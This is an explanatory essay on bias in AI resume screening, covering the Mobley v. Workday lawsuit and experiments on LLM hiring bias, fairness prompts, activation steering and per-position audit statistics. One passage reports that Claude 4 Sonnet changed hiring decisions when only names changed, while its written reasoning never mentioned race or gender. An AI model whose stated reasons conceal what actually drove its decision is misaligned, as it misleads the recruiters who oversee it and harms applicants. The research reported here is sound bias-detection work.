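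Workday sells software and doesn't employ these applicants, so the court first had to decide whether Title VII applied to it. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court refused to treat Workday as an employment agency but accepted that it could be an agent of its customers, who had plausibly delegated to it the task of advancing and rejecting applicants. Trade articles, such as Dunham's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026), sometimes report this as a ruling that Workday is an employer, but "agent" is more accurate.

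In May 2025 Lin let the age claim go forward provisionally as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 could join. Workday had objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied in her order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* that "Allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice." The law firm DWT (2025) notes that the standard at this stage is low and that courts examine the evidence much more closely later.

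Lin's ruling of June 22, 2026 widened the case. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, list its main points:

- California's anti-discrimination law can apply even to applicants in other states, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday runs its screening tools from its California headquarters.
- Under that law, Workday can be liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable.
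- One plaintiff can pursue a disability claim based on proxies, such as signs of medical leave in a work history.
- Another plaintiff can't pursue a claim of bias against Asian Americans, because she hadn't asked permission to add it.

The last point is procedural, and none of the four points is a finding that Workday discriminated. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) quotes the company's reply that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". This defends the technology as name-blind, but the claim is about unequal rates. Both sides could be right about the facts, and the legal question would then be whether the criteria were necessary for the jobs.

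In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes. On November 10 Workday opposed certification and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. She will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of those people. Workday also says the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't.

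That comparison proves little, because most applications fail at any employer. The plaintiffs cite testimony that Workday's system handled more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications. Applicants would mostly report rejection or silence from both kinds of employer whether or not the features were biased. For the same reason, Mobley's long run of rejections is weak evidence of bias by itself. Comparing selection rates by group at similar employers with the features on and off would be far more informative.

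Such evidence may be hard to get. Workday says the data it disclosed don't include applicants' ages. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* also reports a ruling that attorney-client privilege protects the company's bias-testing data, so a vendor can withhold such data from the people suing it.

The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces. Workday disputes this. If the plaintiffs are right, the feedback loop is direct because past hiring shapes the screener, as it did at pymetrics.

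### Removing names

Deleting the name makes a screener name-blind, but both the Texas teaching applications and the Bocconi team's resumes still contained many other clues about the applicant.

Removing only some gender cues can leave much of the bias in place. Rozado had 20 models choose between a man and a woman in 12 situations where being chosen was good, such as a promotion or a mortgage. With gender stated in a separate field, the models chose the woman 56.4 percent of the time. Without the field, they still chose her 54.1 percent of the time, probably because first names remained. In his earlier resume test, replacing the names with neutral labels removed the gap.

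The preference also depended on whether being chosen was good or bad. In 12 situations where it was bad, such as a layoff or an eviction, the models picked the man 51.3 percent of the time. An employer might therefore get different results by asking a model whom to reject instead of whom to advance, though Rozado did not test that with resumes.

A resume can reveal race through a college as well as through a name. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, took anonymous resumes and added membership in an alumni group from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one nearby (Georgetown or Emory). The models favored the applicants from the Black colleges. Colleges also differ in prestige and other ways, so this result alone doesn't prove that the models were responding to race.

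Morehouse is also on Derek Mobley's resume, and his lawyers argue that it could have revealed his race to Workday's software. Karvonen and Marks's result makes it more plausible that software can pick up such a cue, but their models reacted in the opposite direction from the one he alleges. An employer could delete colleges from resumes too, but would lose information that many recruiters want.

### Telling the model to be fair

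Early experiments suggested that a sentence or two in the prompt could remove bias. Karvonen and Marks tested four such instructions, from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. They used 111 real IT resumes and a set of invented scenarios, and changed the names to signal race and gender. The instructions worked with a bare prompt, and the racial gap in interview rates was below 2 percentage points in all four open models.

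The researchers then added details a real employer would include, such as the company's name, location and text about its culture from its careers page, while keeping the instructions the same. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small rose from 2 points to 11, and racial gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gaps reached 12 points across the experiments. Every gap favored Black applicants over White applicants or women over men, and the gender gaps were smaller.

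The praise for diversity in Meta's text probably doesn't explain the gaps, which stayed about the same size when the researchers deleted those phrases. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. This fragility is a bigger problem for employers than any single measured gap, because an employer could test a prompt, find it fair, and then make it unfair by adding a paragraph about the company.

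Reading the model's reasons doesn't help either. The researchers collected 63 resumes on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. A recruiter reviewing those explanations would have seen no sign of bias, which is a serious weakness in any plan that relies on people checking applications one at a time.

The experiment used models from 2024 and 2025, and most of its prompts lacked a detailed job description, so the gaps may differ in current systems. But its main finding, that instructions to be fair did little, matches the results of the Bocconi and Texas experiments.

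### Changing the model's internals

Karvonen and Marks also tried editing a model's activations, the list of numbers that each layer computes for every word fragment. They looked for a direction in those numbers that separates Black from White applicants, and another that separates men from women. For each trait, and at every layer, they did the following:

1. They ran invented scenarios through the model and averaged the activations for each group, giving *r*₁ and *r*₂.
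2. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each number by its usual variation, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives the direction *u*.
3. They found the midpoint between the groups along that direction, *b* = (*r*₁ · *u* + *r*₂ · *u*) / 2.
4. While the model processed a resume, they moved every activation *v* to the midpoint:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*

Suppose each activation had only two numbers that varied equally. If the averages were (3, 1) for one group and (1, 1) for the other, *u* would be (1, 0) and *b* would be 2. Activations of (2.8, 5) and (1.3, 5) would then both become (2, 5). The first number would no longer distinguish the applicants, and the second, which might reflect their experience, would be unchanged.

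Setting the first number to zero is a cruder method than moving it to the midpoint. It worked on two models but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, perhaps because zero was far from the values they normally produce.

With this change, the gaps usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5 points, even with the company details that had made the instructions ineffective. The researchers had found the race direction using invented scenarios that contained no college cues, yet the change also reduced the preference for applicants from Black colleges, which is good evidence that the models had been responding partly to race. Most models lost little general ability. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell by less than half a point for Mistral Small and Gemma-2, 1.1 points for the larger Gemma-3 and 3.7 points for the smaller one.

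This is the most convincing of the technical remedies, but it has limits. An employer can't apply it to a commercial model whose internals only the developer can access, and the researchers tested it only on open models. Their tests covered two racial groups and two genders, but not age or disability, where other experiments found penalties. The remaining gap of up to 2.5 points is also no smaller than the 2.1-point gap among the human employers in Kline and colleagues' experiment.

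The change also helps meet only the name-blind standard. In these tests it took away an advantage from Black and female applicants, which someone who favors the corrective standard might regret. It wouldn't raise the selection ratio in the earlier example to 1 either, because the men and women in that pool had different qualifications.

### Auditing each position

An employer needs to check whether any remedy worked, but pooled results can hide large gaps in particular jobs, as they did in the pymetrics records. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers who analyzed those records, told Dunham that the hiring firm, not the vendor, faces the legal risk. A firm that relies on a vendor's overall audit may therefore be liable for a gap that the audit could not show.

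Testing each position separately has a cost, since most positions have few applicants. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between pass rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5 percent level, an auditor needs about this many applicants in each group:

*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If 50 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other pass, an auditor needs about 385 people per group to detect the difference. If the rates are 10 and 8 percent, the selection ratio is still 0.8, but the auditor needs about 3,200 people per group, more than the total number of applicants for the average pymetrics position. The auditor must also correct for testing many positions at once.

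A shortage of applicants doesn't limit name experiments, because an auditor can test as many pairs of names as needed with the employer's actual prompt, job description and cutoff. The experiments miss bias that enters through colleges, career gaps or wording, which only real applicants' outcomes can reveal. Rozado recommends both hiding demographic cues and monitoring group outcomes, and it makes sense for audits to combine that monitoring with name experiments on each position. The auditor should repeat the experiments whenever the employer changes the prompt or the vendor changes the model, since either can bring a preference back.
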